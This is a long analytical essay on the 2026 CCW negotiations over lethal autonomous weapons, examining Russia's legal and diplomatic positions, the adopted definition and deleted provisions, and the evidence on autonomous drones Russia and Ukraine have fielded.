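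The rules on command responsibility fit the weapon itself less well, because a drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime that its commander fails to prevent. The officer who launched it is responsible as the attacker, for what that officer knew and did. If the officer acted reasonably, there may have been no violation for a superior to prevent.

Defenders of existing law can fairly reply that this is how the law treats every weapon. Proof is often the larger difficulty, because a government can keep the test results, the review and the weapon's records secret. The traceability rule in the expert group's August draft would help with the records but would not create a court to hear the case.

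### The Martens clause

Under the Martens clause, the principles of humanity and public conscience protect people in cases no treaty covers. The clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a lawyer who represented Russia at the Hague peace conference of 1899. States have repeated it in later treaties, including Additional Protocol I and the preamble to the CCW.

The Martens Clause can be read modestly, to mean that a weapon is not lawful merely because no treaty mentions it, or more ambitiously, to mean that a weapon is already illegal if it offends the public conscience. Russia appears to hold the modest view. Mako reports that Russia counts the clause among the rules that already govern autonomous weapons, but in 2024 Russia denied that humanity and conscience could be the "sole sufficient condition" for a ban.

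Russia's position has some legal support. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice affirmed that the Martens clause still applied, but found no complete ban on those weapons there or elsewhere in international law. The clause also appeals to public conscience, which is hard to establish because governments would disagree about whether to look for it in opinion polls, UN votes or the statements of religious leaders.

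But if Russia is right that the clause cannot ban a weapon by itself, governments that think it inhumane for a machine to select people to kill need a treaty to ban such weapons.

### How much a treaty would add

The ICRC and Russia hold opposing positions, but they agree that existing law already covers much of what the ICRC proposes. The ICRC reads the law as already prohibiting weapons whose users cannot direct them or limit their effects, and it holds that a rigorous review should already lead armies to adopt many of its proposed limits. A treaty would mainly give armies a common text for those rules. But the ICRC's working paper presents two of its proposals, a ban on targeting people and a restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature, as "additional and complementary" to existing law.

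An agreed text can still help by setting specific limits where a general duty leaves room for disagreement. In 1907 states agreed rules for automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. An unanchored mine had to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it lost control of it. With only a general duty to protect peaceful shipping, a navy could have thought a day or a week was soon enough. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly set a time limit for a truck-hunting drone.

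Russia's 2024 submission said that "faithful implementation" of existing law could address the concerns about autonomous weapons. In response, Mako cites the war in Ukraine, where Russian forces fly some drones on fibre-optic cables that jamming cannot interrupt. An operator controls these drones in real time, yet Mako writes that Russian forces have used them to attack civilians deliberately. This damages Russia's credibility as a defender of the law, but it does not show that the law has a gap. Existing law plainly forbids such attacks, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not stop an operator who intends to carry them out.

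The truck example is a better test of Russia's claim because the commander wants to obey the law and knows the weapon will probably hit four civilian trucks. The commander would have to cancel the launch under the ICRC's reading, but a more lenient reading might allow it. No existing treaty makes clear which reading is correct.

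## Whether the terms are settled enough to write rules

Russia argues that, given this kind of uncertainty, states must agree on terms before they discuss new rules. The expert group had agreed on some terms about six weeks before Postnikov's interview. It adopted its final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3; UNODA, 2026) by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dated the agreement to Saturday, possibly because the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed stopping the clock on Friday evening so that delegates could finish.

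The main part of the report is a set of non-binding paragraphs, called elements, that states could use to build a treaty, a declaration or guidelines. The group recommended that the November conference endorse them and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The elements begin with the definition, in paragraph 25. Diplomats call it a "working characterization", which is a more tentative term.

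### The definition, phrase by phrase

By December 2025, the group had provisionally agreed on a description of an autonomous weapon. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that the chair circulated that month, describes it as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon and other technical parts, which can "identify, select, and engage a target" while no human operator intervenes in those steps. The adopted paragraph builds on this description but refers to what a system "is capable of", and it distinguishes targets that people choose from targets that the system chooses. On 4 September, the chair explained how to read the adopted paragraph, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

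Because the combination has to be "functionally integrated", its parts can be in different places. A radar on a hill, a computer in a van and a launcher in a wood could together be one autonomous weapon. But the combination must include a weapon, so the December description does not cover software that only draws up a list of targets for officers, however much they rely on it. The description also does not require AI.

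The word "and" in "identify, select, and engage" means that a system must do all three to count as an autonomous weapon. A system that finds a tank and then waits for a person to approve the shot does not qualify. The words about human intervention apply only while the system is carrying out these tasks, so switching it on beforehand does not count as intervening.

The chair took most trouble over the phrase "is capable of". He said that it governs everything that follows it, and that neither what a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the definition by selling an armed drone as a reconnaissance aircraft. But the phrase also covers a gun with an automatic mode that its crew never uses, and negotiators would have to decide which rules should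 apply when the crew aims such a gun by hand.

The word "lethal" narrows the definition less than it appears to. The December draft still covered weapons used only to destroy objects or cause injury. On the final day, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that delegations were still debating the word "lethality". The chair's explanation that afternoon pointed to a broad reading, in which a system with the relevant capability counts regardless of its effect when used.

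The hardest line to draw is between choosing a target and describing one. If people give the weapon a "set of potential targets or characteristics thereof", such as the shapes of military trucks, it is still autonomous, because it selects which trucks to attack. If people choose a "specific group of targets" themselves, it evidently is not. Suppose an officer sees eight trucks on a bridge and sends eight drones to destroy them. The officer has chosen the group, even if the drones decide among themselves which truck each will hit. If the officer instead sends the drones to destroy any military truck in the valley, they are autonomous weapons.

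The chair gave "a particular formation that the personnel identified" as an example of a specific group. An army might stretch this to a whole brigade and claim that its officers had chosen several hundred vehicles, though nobody had looked at most of them. Under the chair's explanation, that claim would probably fail if the drones had to work out which vehicles belonged to the brigade, because the system would then be determining what to attack.

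The chair's explanation has some weight, since only Türkiye spoke after it and did not dispute it. A week later, Ireland and Colombia told the November conference's preparatory committee that the explanation should be part of the basis for future work, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. But states did not adopt it as a paragraph of the report.

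The definition is also provisional. The December draft allowed for later changes and for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and Türkiye stated for the record that the near-final paragraph did not prejudge future understandings. A country could therefore accept the definition in September and still ask negotiators to exempt its navy's anti-missile guns.

### Russia's narrower definition

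In its earlier papers, Russia defined autonomous weapons as fully autonomous unmanned systems, other than munitions, that carry out their missions without any operator involvement. The two definitions classify familiar weapons quite differently.

| Weapon | The group's definition | Russia's earlier definition |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine with a pressure fuse | Doubtful, since the fuse hardly "identifies" anything | Not covered, because it is a munition |
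| Ship's gun that can shoot down missiles automatically | Covered, unless states exempt it later | Probably not covered, because a crew supervises it |
| Drone that homes on a truck its pilot marked | Not covered if it can attack only that truck | Not covered |
| Drone that picks its own truck and explodes on it | Covered | Probably not covered, because it is arguably a munition |
| Drone that picks its own truck, drops a bomb and flies home | Covered | Covered if no operator takes part |

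The last two drones could carry the same software and make the same mistakes about civilian trucks. Russia's definition would distinguish them by whether the aircraft survives the attack, which affects the army's budget but doesn't change the danger to a truck's driver. The definition would probably also exclude the radar-hunting Harpy.

Requiring full autonomy narrows the class further. If any operator involvement takes a weapon outside the definition, a manufacturer could add a recall button and argue that the weapon no longer qualifies, even if nobody was likely to press the button in time.

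A narrow definition is reasonable. Homing torpedoes and anti-ship missiles have chosen among possible targets for decades, and a government may accept a strict rule more readily if the rule does not affect a large part of its existing arsenal. This argument would support Russia's wording better if Russia were willing to restrict the weapons that a narrow definition covers, but it sees no grounds for new restrictions on any autonomous weapon.

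The drone that homes on a marked truck remains a hard case under the group's definition. If its software can also switch to another truck after losing the first, it has the capability the chair described, even on a mission where it stays with the truck the pilot chose. One part of paragraph 25 would then seem to include the drone and another to exclude it. The chair said the parts must be read together but did not discuss a weapon with both modes. A treaty would have to settle this, perhaps by applying its rules only when target switching is turned on.

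Russia joined the consensus on a definition much wider than its own. It can still ask for exclusions, but it can no longer say that states lack a common description of the weapons they are discussing.

### What disappeared from the text

The text changed several times in 2026. The chair revised the December draft on 5 June, included the result in a draft final report in July, and circulated another revision on the morning of 3 September, with a day and a half left. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's meeting, shows that the revision was fairly well received. South Korea was ready to accept it as it stood, and Canada and Brazil both called it a landing zone. Brazil added that any further dilution would be "untenable", and Switzerland warned that more deletions could jeopardize the whole package.

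*US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, summarises a Washington Post report of 26 September that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the final day. They also removed a requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that humans review AI-identified targets before an attack. The Post relied on documents and on three unnamed people familiar with the closed discussions. The State Department and the Russian Foreign Ministry did not respond to its questions.

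Delegates' statements and the earlier drafts confirm many of the changes.

| Provision | Where it appeared | The adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| No use of weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited | December and July drafts | Absent, according to Brazil and the Red Cross |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | July draft | Absent, according to Norway and Cuba |
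| Due regard for ethical considerations | December draft | Absent, according to Ireland and Cuba |
| Human assessment of legal duties, especially in target selection | December draft | Unclear; the Post reports the loss of a human review of targets |
| No major change to the mission by the system without human intervention | December draft | Absent, according to France and Norway |
| Legal review after significant modifications | December draft | Absent, according to France and Ireland |
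| Limits on making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons | December draft | Absent; the chair took them out on 3 September |

The loss of "predictable" and "reliable" is well documented. The ICRC working paper places both requirements in paragraph 39(c) of the July draft, together with traceability and explainability. On 3 September the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard certain terms in paragraph 39 as agreed legal language, and he tried to keep them by adding explanations. He was almost certainly referring to these four terms, which must then have been dropped in the last day and a half. Brazil was mistaken in saying that all previous versions of the rolling text had contained the language on predictability, reliability and traceability. The December draft contained none of those words and required only that the people responsible be able to anticipate and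 control a weapon's effects.

The adopted report also clearly dropped the December draft's call for "due regard for ethical considerations" in the chain of command. Ireland, Panama and Cuba all regretted in September that the report had nothing similar.

The evidence is weaker for the human review of targets. The December draft called for a human to assess legal obligations, particularly the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. A person could do this before launch, without seeing each target. Requiring a person to approve every target before the weapon fired would have banned the use of autonomous weapons altogether, because a weapon used that way would not meet the group's definition. South Korea, Japan and Australia are unlikely to have welcomed such a draft. The Post's sources may have been loosely describing the December clause or a later version of it.

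Perhaps the most important deletion is missing from the Post's list, as IANS gives it. The December draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. This would have applied to a truck-hunting drone whose owner did not know how mud affected its software. The ICRC told the preparatory committee that a prohibition on unpredictable weapons had broad support throughout the talks but was not in the final text.

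It is harder to establish who was responsible for the changes than what they were. Two diplomatic sources told Le Poidevin on 4 September that the United States and Russia had proposed late deletions. Human Rights Watch also blamed the two governments, but observers had been asked to leave the closed session. Austria complained on the record that "a few delegations" had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, but did not name them. These accounts agree well enough to make the Post's story credible, but they do not show which government asked for which deletion.

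One of the cuts came from the chair, who preferred to remove the paragraph on making and transferring weapons and leave the subject for possible negotiations. He explained on 3 September that some delegations would not accept "shall" in the paragraph because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

The American role in the deletions is a little surprising, because the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contains several provisions similar to the deleted ones, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua. President Trump had ordered an update of the directive in June. Washington may have disliked the wording in Geneva, or it may have been willing to impose such limits on itself but not to help make them an international standard.

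### Whether the edits only tidied the law

Kozyulin, the Diplomatic Academy researcher, defended the edits, saying they removed value judgements and matched the text to humanitarian law. He also complained to Lenta.ru that some other participants had tried to insert norms on human rights and ethics that blurred the document, and that certain "superficial experts" were more of a hindrance than a help.

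His explanation fits the deletion on ethics. An officer told to have "due regard for ethical considerations" would not know what to do differently, and two officers with different morals could both claim to have complied. His explanation also partly fits the deletion of predictability and reliability, since they are not standard terms in humanitarian law and no weapon is perfectly reliable. The natural remedy was to explain the terms, as the chair tried to do, but the group dropped them instead.

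The explanation fails for the prohibition on effects that cannot be limited. Additional Protocol I already forbids, as indiscriminate, attacks by means whose effects an army cannot limit as the protocol requires. The draft added only that the army must be able to anticipate those effects, which seems to follow, because it can hardly limit what it cannot foresee. A lawyer who thought the addition went too far could have deleted one word and kept the rest. Brazil complained that without the provision the report failed to recognise obligations that states already have.

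Requiring a new review after major changes to a weapon's software, or barring the weapon from changing its own mission, also involves little value judgement. A government might object that such measures are too burdensome or expose secrets, but these are practical objections.

Kozyulin's complaint about human rights is about another change. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report narrowed the legal framework from international law in general to humanitarian law. The chair, Brazil and Ireland described the part on human control slightly differently, as requiring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Human rights law still partly applies in war, so this phrase may cover a small part of it. But because the phrase is limited to armed conflict, it would not help much with the ICRC's worry that police forces could acquire weapons designed to target people.

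### How much control, and by whom

Russia repeated to the preparatory committee that human control is important but that each state should choose what form that control takes. Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control and warned against "a myriad of national approaches". Mexico regretted that the report did not define human judgement and control more clearly.

The adopted report does not resolve this disagreement. The December draft had referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". After the adoption, the American, Brazilian, Norwegian and ICRC delegates all said "control and human judgment" instead. The new order may be only a matter of style, but "human" now clearly describes only judgement, when before it could also describe control. A government could argue that the control need not be human, as Russia's mention of an "upper-level control system" already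 suggests. France, however, said that the report reaffirmed human control over these systems.

Other governments recorded their own readings. Italy said people could exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". Türkiye said the references to control set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis on the legal blog EJIL: Talk!, has the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?", a question that fits the paragraphs on human control even better than the definition.

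Under Russia's approach, an army could send a truck-hunting drone over a valley for two days if it trained the officer who plans the mission and tested the drone at the factory. Many of Russia's critics would also want limits on how long and where the drone operates, and a way for someone to stop it if refugees entered the valley. The December draft listed all these measures. The ICRC told the committee that the adopted report instead restates general rules and lacks the specific operational guidance that developers and users need. Norway said that finding the limits of acceptable autonomy "remains ahead of us".

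Russia is right that one form of control would not suit every weapon. A sailor supervising an anti-missile gun has seconds to react, while the operator of a slow drone may have an hour. The phrase "context-appropriate" was meant to allow for this. A rule could require every military to limit how long a weapon operates and over what area, without setting the same time limit for a gun and a drone. Austria's objection is also sound, because if each state decides both how to control its weapons and whether it has done enough, no one else can say that it has failed.

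### A text that both sides could praise

Postnikov said in October that the report took full account of Russian priorities. More than 70 states had called the group's elements a sufficient basis for negotiating. One text is unlikely to have satisfied both Russia and so many governments that want rules Russia opposes.

This is because they were mostly praising different versions of the text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, counts 46 states that had backed negotiations on the basis of the text by the end of 2025. Another 26 did so at the March session and four more in the final week, for a total of 76. Seventy of them are parties to the convention, about 55% of its 128 parties. But their statements referred to drafts from May 2025 to 31 August 2026, before the last deletions, while Postnikov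 was talking about what remained afterwards.

The figure of 76 therefore cannot be used as a count of support for the adopted report. But much of the support seems to have survived. The following week, Norway called the elements a sufficient basis for negotiations despite their "clear shortcomings", and Ireland called them a minimal basis. Cuba considered them weakened but still sufficient. These governments hoped to restore the missing provisions during negotiations, so an agreed text with gaps was more useful to them than a complete one that Russia or the United States had rejected.

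Postnikov's claim is believable too. Russia spoke more often than any other country at the March session, by Automated Decision Research's count. The report contains no ban on weapons that target people and leaves open how much human control is required. But if the report fully reflects Russian priorities, so does its definition, and Russia cannot easily cite a lack of agreed terms as a reason to postpone rules on autonomous weapons. Russia can reply that the definition is provisional, which is fair but true of any definition before a treaty is finished. It can also reply that states have still not defined AI, but this matters less because a rule on these weapons need not mention AI.

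### The work that remains

France told the preparatory committee that experts still had to discuss legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system's power to change its own mission, the technical side of testing, and how accountability would work in practice. The United States wanted more time to discuss how existing law applies and when modifications require a review. It suggested a mandate of several years, with more meetings and specialised subgroups.

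Some of this work is difficult. Engineers may need months to agree on what counts as a realistic test of software that behaves differently in rain. But several items on these lists were in the chair's drafts until shortly before the end. The December draft, for example, called for a review after changes that had a "significant impact" on how a weapon selects and attacks targets. A government that helps remove such a sentence and then lists the same issue as unresolved is partly responsible for the delay.

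Little of the remaining work concerns terminology. Negotiators would have to clarify the status of mines, guns with an automatic mode and drones that can switch targets, but they could do this while writing the rules, as earlier negotiators did. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers defines "permanent blindness" but not "laser". Norway similarly proposed in September that states resolve the outstanding issues in the negotiations themselves, with separate specialist meetings where necessary.

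Austria doubted that another round of discussion without a negotiating mandate would resolve anything, since the same delegations would return to the same disagreements. The mandate the parties agreed in November, however, requires a draft instrument by 2028. To write one, the expert group will have to decide how long a drone may search, who must be able to stop it and when its software needs another review. An agreed glossary would help delegates discuss those questions but would not answer them.

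## The autonomous weapons Russia builds and uses

Russia has probably used at least two autonomous weapons, so a rule on how long a drone may search, or on who must be able to stop it, could restrict weapons it already has. The fullest public account is *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". The paper draws on Russian documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, so much of its evidence from the front comes from soldiers fighting Russia.

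### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

An ordinary attack drone sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio. If defenders jam the radio link, the pilot can no longer see or steer, and the drone usually misses. A fibre-optic cable avoids the problem, but its weight reduces the amount of explosive the drone can carry. Alternatively, software can steer the drone over the last stretch to a target the pilot has already marked. If the software also searches for the target, the drone doesn't need a link that could be jammed.

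CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, estimates that autonomous navigation raises a drone's chance of success from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army then needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Manufacturers have an incentive to quote high figures, but even half that improvement would give commanders a strong reason to use autonomous navigation.

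Jamming therefore works against a safeguard that many governments want, because an operator needs the radio link to call off an attack. A drone without a link to its operator can still switch itself off after a set time, as the Red Cross proposes, but nobody can call off its attack if refugees appear on the road. Armies can keep a pilot in control by using fibre-optic drones, if they accept the limits of the cable.

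### What the weapons are reported to do

| Weapon | What the machine reportedly does | What a person decides | Main evidence | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet | Refines the final approach | The target | Operator's interview, video, company claims | Fairly sure |
| Molniya, standard model | Finishes the attack if the link fails | The target | Russian and Ukrainian military sources | Fairly sure |
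| Geran with stored images | Finds its way without satellites | The destination | Ukrainian defence adviser | Fairly sure |
| Geran-2 with radar seeker | Homes in on air-defence radars | The area, or perhaps a particular radar | Recovered parts | Sure about the parts, less so about their use |
| V2U | Searches for and selects targets | The launch and the planned mission | Recovered drones, observed behaviour | Likely |
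| Molniya with added computer | Selects the final target | The general direction and the types of target | Wreckage, Ukrainian investigators | Likely, but all from one side |
| S-71M missile | May search for and select targets | Unknown | A recovered computer module | Weak |

The Lancet is Russia's best-known loitering munition, a drone that can wait in the air before diving on its target. Normally a reconnaissance drone finds the target and people at a ground station select it. One operator said in an interview that near the end of the flight he can turn on an AI feature that "takes over and does the job". The manufacturer, ZALA Aero, reported that Lancets had hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the video thought a person was steering the Lancets. The specialists could have made the Russian weapon sound more frightening but didn't, which makes Ukrainian assessments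 of other drones a little more believable.

Russia uses far more Molniya drones than Lancets, and the Molniya is much cheaper. CSIS cites reports of about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancet launches. The pilot locks on to a target, and the drone continues by itself if it loses contact with the pilot. Its standard software follows a moving object that stands out from the background but cannot tell a tank from a bus. Most proposed rules would allow this kind of drone as long as it attacked only what the pilot had marked.

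News reports about "AI drones" often confuse navigation with the choice of a target. The Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, is a long-range attack drone that flies to a destination entered before launch. CSIS (2026) cites a Ukrainian air force official who claimed in early 2026 that jamming stopped nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks. The Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov has warned that Gerans can now find their way by comparing the ground with stored pictures, Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*. This method, similar to one American Tomahawk missiles used in the 1980s, guides the drone to a destination that a person still chooses.

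In August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) listed parts of a seeker that Russia had begun fitting to the Geran-2 to find and attack air-defence radars. If crews send a Geran-2 with this seeker to look for any radar in an area, it selects its own target, much as the Harpy does. This may be the clearest example of an autonomous weapon in Russian service, yet it has attracted little attention. The Red Cross would allow this kind of weapon away from civilians.

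### The V2U

Ukraine's military intelligence first noticed the V2U at a public event in Kazan in September 2024 and published details in June 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) relayed the claim that it could use AI to navigate and strike, but added the caveat "if these reports are true". Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* noted that an operator could also fly it, according to the same agency. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify targets and some communication with that operator.

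The evidence became stronger that autumn. V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 carried mobile network modems, but those from October and November had no means of outside communication, so nobody can have been flying them remotely. This does not prove that they chose their own targets, because a cruise missile can also fly to fixed coordinates without a link. But they also carried a computer powerful enough to recognise objects, and reportedly software trained to do so, which a weapon flying to fixed coordinates would have little need for.

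In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after coming across vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS treats this as a sign that the drones decided as a group, but V2Us still had modems at the time, so an operator might have redirected them. CSIS also acknowledges that it is only inferring that the drones coordinate by recognising markings on one another's wings. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records injuries at a market, but it relies on Ukrainian news reports and so adds no independent confirmation.

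The V2U is likely autonomous, but how well it distinguishes targets is much less clear. Calibre Defence thought software could recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers quite easily but would struggle with the civilian vehicles that both armies use near the front, unless it detected uniformed soldiers getting in.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. The New York Times reported on 24 August that AI had guided the drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) stated this as fact in their headlines. Tu.no's Norwegian headline, *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), more carefully attributed it to Ukraine. All of these stories come from one newspaper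 investigation, so they do not corroborate each other.

Ukrainian specialists examined wreckage from this attack and several others, and officials showed the newspaper's reporters two of the guidance systems. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the operators had only pointed the drone, a Molniya with an added computer, in a general direction. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of such a drone killing civilians. BlackSeaNews' *Мини-компьютер Nvidia обнаружили в самонаводящихся российских дронах* reports that, according to Ukrainian experts, the drone's computer was programmed to recognise petrol stations, among other objects.

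If they are right, people made the most important decision before the drone took off. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, so programming a machine to attack petrol stations in general would be very hard to defend under existing law, whichever one the machine then selected. Russia could argue from this that no new law is needed. But the Red Cross proposes limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, which would have ruled out petrol stations without any argument about who used them.

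The deaths are weaker evidence about autonomy, since the drone missed its target, as piloted drones also do. El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), a Spanish version of the Times article, contrasts the Red Cross's opposition to such weapons with some experts' view that they are safer, but one crash cannot show which view is right.

Evidence from recovered computers calls for similar caution. Ukraine's military intelligence found the same commercial module, made by the American company Nvidia, in the new S-71M missile and wrote that it "may indicate" the use of AI. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) lists several types of weapon that contain it. Nvidia sells the module to students and start-ups for many purposes. Its presence shows that the missile could analyse pictures on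 board, but the missile might use them for navigation.

### The institutions

Russia has reorganised its armed forces around drones. In August 2024 the Defence Ministry set up the Rubicon centre, an elite drone unit whose members also train other soldiers. In December 2024 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced plans for a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Russia created the branch in 2025, with Rubicon as its leading formation, and it may get its own academy in 2027.

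Russia is giving AI a larger place in its weapons plans. President Putin told the Military-Industrial Commission in April 2025 that AI would be decisive for future weapons, and in June he ordered that the next armament programme, a classified ten-year plan, include it on a large scale. A presidential commission on AI, established in February 2026, includes the defence minister and the head of the FSB security service. The Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study, reports that a co-founder of the drone maker Albatros had already told the defence ministry in 2023 about talks with software developers on a guidance system for small attack drones.

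This is good evidence that the Russian state wants drones and military AI, but it doesn't show that all the money goes to machines that pick their own targets. Rubicon became feared for the skill of its operators, and much of what Putin described concerns command systems. Russian companies also promise more than they deliver. Kronshtadt, once a leading developer, has promoted swarms of cooperating drones since 2021, but CSIS found no sign that the army had ever used such a swarm. By August 2025, observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

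### Ukraine's own programmes

Ukraine faces the same jamming with fewer soldiers. Its officers and manufacturers told CSIS they want machines to replace people in direct combat. In an interview quoted in Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then deputy prime minister, said, "We strive for full autonomy." Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon.

Ukraine's forces are known to use more modest systems. In 2024 they began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, while Ukrainian industry built nearly two million drones of all kinds. In June 2025 Ukraine sent 117 drones against Russian bomber bases. People chose the targets, but the drones could finish an attack on their own if they lost contact. By January 2026 both armies had drones that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack on their own, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*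 (2026), which summarises another New York Times report. CSIS's earlier paper on Ukraine says that people still made the decisions to attack.

Ukraine may have let machines choose people to kill before Russia showed the V2U in public. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a claim, made public in June, that Ukrainian forces tested drones near Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024 which killed Russian soldiers without human oversight after somebody switched on a "Terminator mode". Nobody has confirmed the claim. Litnarovych's *Russia Claims Ukraine Is Using AI Drones That Lock Onto Faces* reports a pro-war Russian channel's allegation that Ukrainian drones guide themselves by faces and body heat, and notes that nobody has verified it. Such claims deserve at least as much suspicion as Ukrainian claims about Russia, and probably more when no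 one outside the war has seen any parts of the drones.

Ukraine was slow to support rules on autonomous weapons at the Geneva talks. Bruun and colleagues' list of the 42 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate in September 2025 does not include it. By November 2026, the Guardian counted Ukraine among the states supporting a protocol or willing to consider one. A treaty that allowed drones with a marked target would not restrict most of Ukraine's known arsenal, but a ban on targeting people would affect any weapon like the one allegedly tested at Chasiv Yar.

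### The old argument that the weapons did not exist

Russia's argument that no working samples of autonomous weapons existed dates from November 2017, almost seven years before anyone outside Russia is known to have noticed the V2U, so it would be unfair to cite the V2U as proof that Russian diplomats were lying then. They could make the argument only because they defined autonomous weapons narrowly enough to exclude the Harpy. But if they meant a new kind of drone that uses AI to find its own target, the claim was at least arguable at the time.

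The argument implied that limits could wait until autonomous weapons existed. They probably exist now, and Russia still sees no need for limits. A government can honestly change its reasons as facts change, but the change makes any promise that a later time will be better for agreeing limits less credible.

### Who has "serious work" in the field

Postnikov told Interfax that the states seeking an immediate ban "as a rule" have no serious work of their own on autonomous weapons. Almost no government seeks an immediate ban, so the remark is more interesting as a claim about governments that support binding rules. The comparison below also counts large arms makers, because governments keep many programmes secret.

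| | Backs or is open to negotiating rules | Resists binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Known developer or large arms industry | Brazil, China, France, Germany, Italy, Sweden, Ukraine | Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, United States |
| Few or no known programmes | Costa Rica, Panama, Sierra Leone, Uruguay and many others | Mali |

The bottom left of the table supports Postnikov, since none of the fourteen governments that sponsored a draft protocol in 2023 is a leading developer. The sponsors included Argentina, Colombia, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and the Philippines. The top right also supports him, since most of the best-known developers do resist.

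China is the most important exception. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research group, says China and the United States are widely thought to be well ahead of the Russian and Ukrainian armies, and describes a Chinese mothership aircraft meant to carry 100 autonomous drones. But Beijing's support for rules may mean little, because it defines unacceptable weapons narrowly. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* calls China's position strategically ambiguous and notes that it has not slowed the Chinese army.

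The European countries are only partial exceptions. France, Germany, Italy and Sweden signed the statement of the 42, which left open whether the result should be binding, and in November 2026 France and Germany wanted to keep that question open. All four are willing to discuss limits on weapons their own companies could build, which one would not expect from Postnikov's remark, but they are not committed to a ban. Brazil is a clearer exception because it is one of the seven sponsors of a one-year negotiation. Mali is the opposite kind of exception. It voted with Russia against the first General Assembly resolution on the subject, presumably for reasons other than protecting an advanced weapons programme.

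The remark describes a real tendency, but there are exceptions. It is also less damaging than it sounds. Most countries have no serious programme, so most supporters of almost any rule on advanced weapons would have none either.

Even if the remark were true without exception, it would be weak evidence about whether the rules are a good idea. Countries without the weapons may still be attacked with them. An unnamed diplomat quoted by Project Ploughshares expected armies to test and use them mostly in the Global South. Such countries can demand limits without giving up anything themselves, and developers know more about what software can do. Negotiators should listen to engineers about whether a drone can reliably switch itself off after an hour. But knowing how to build the drone gives a government no special authority on whether the drone should be allowed to search a town, and a government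 that owns one has an interest in the answer.

The remark also seems inconsistent with Postnikov's complaint, in the same interview, about Western countries protecting their lead. If a technical lead should not decide the rules, it is hard to see why the lack of one should count against a country that proposes rules.

### What the evidence shows about motive

Russia has a military interest in avoiding strict rules. A requirement that a person be able to stop an attack would affect the later V2U drones, and a rule limiting attacks to military objects would affect a drone programmed to look for petrol stations. The immediate effect would be moderate, because people choose the targets for the Lancet, the standard Molniya and the ordinary Geran. Strict rules would limit Russia more in the future, as jamming gets worse and the software gets better.

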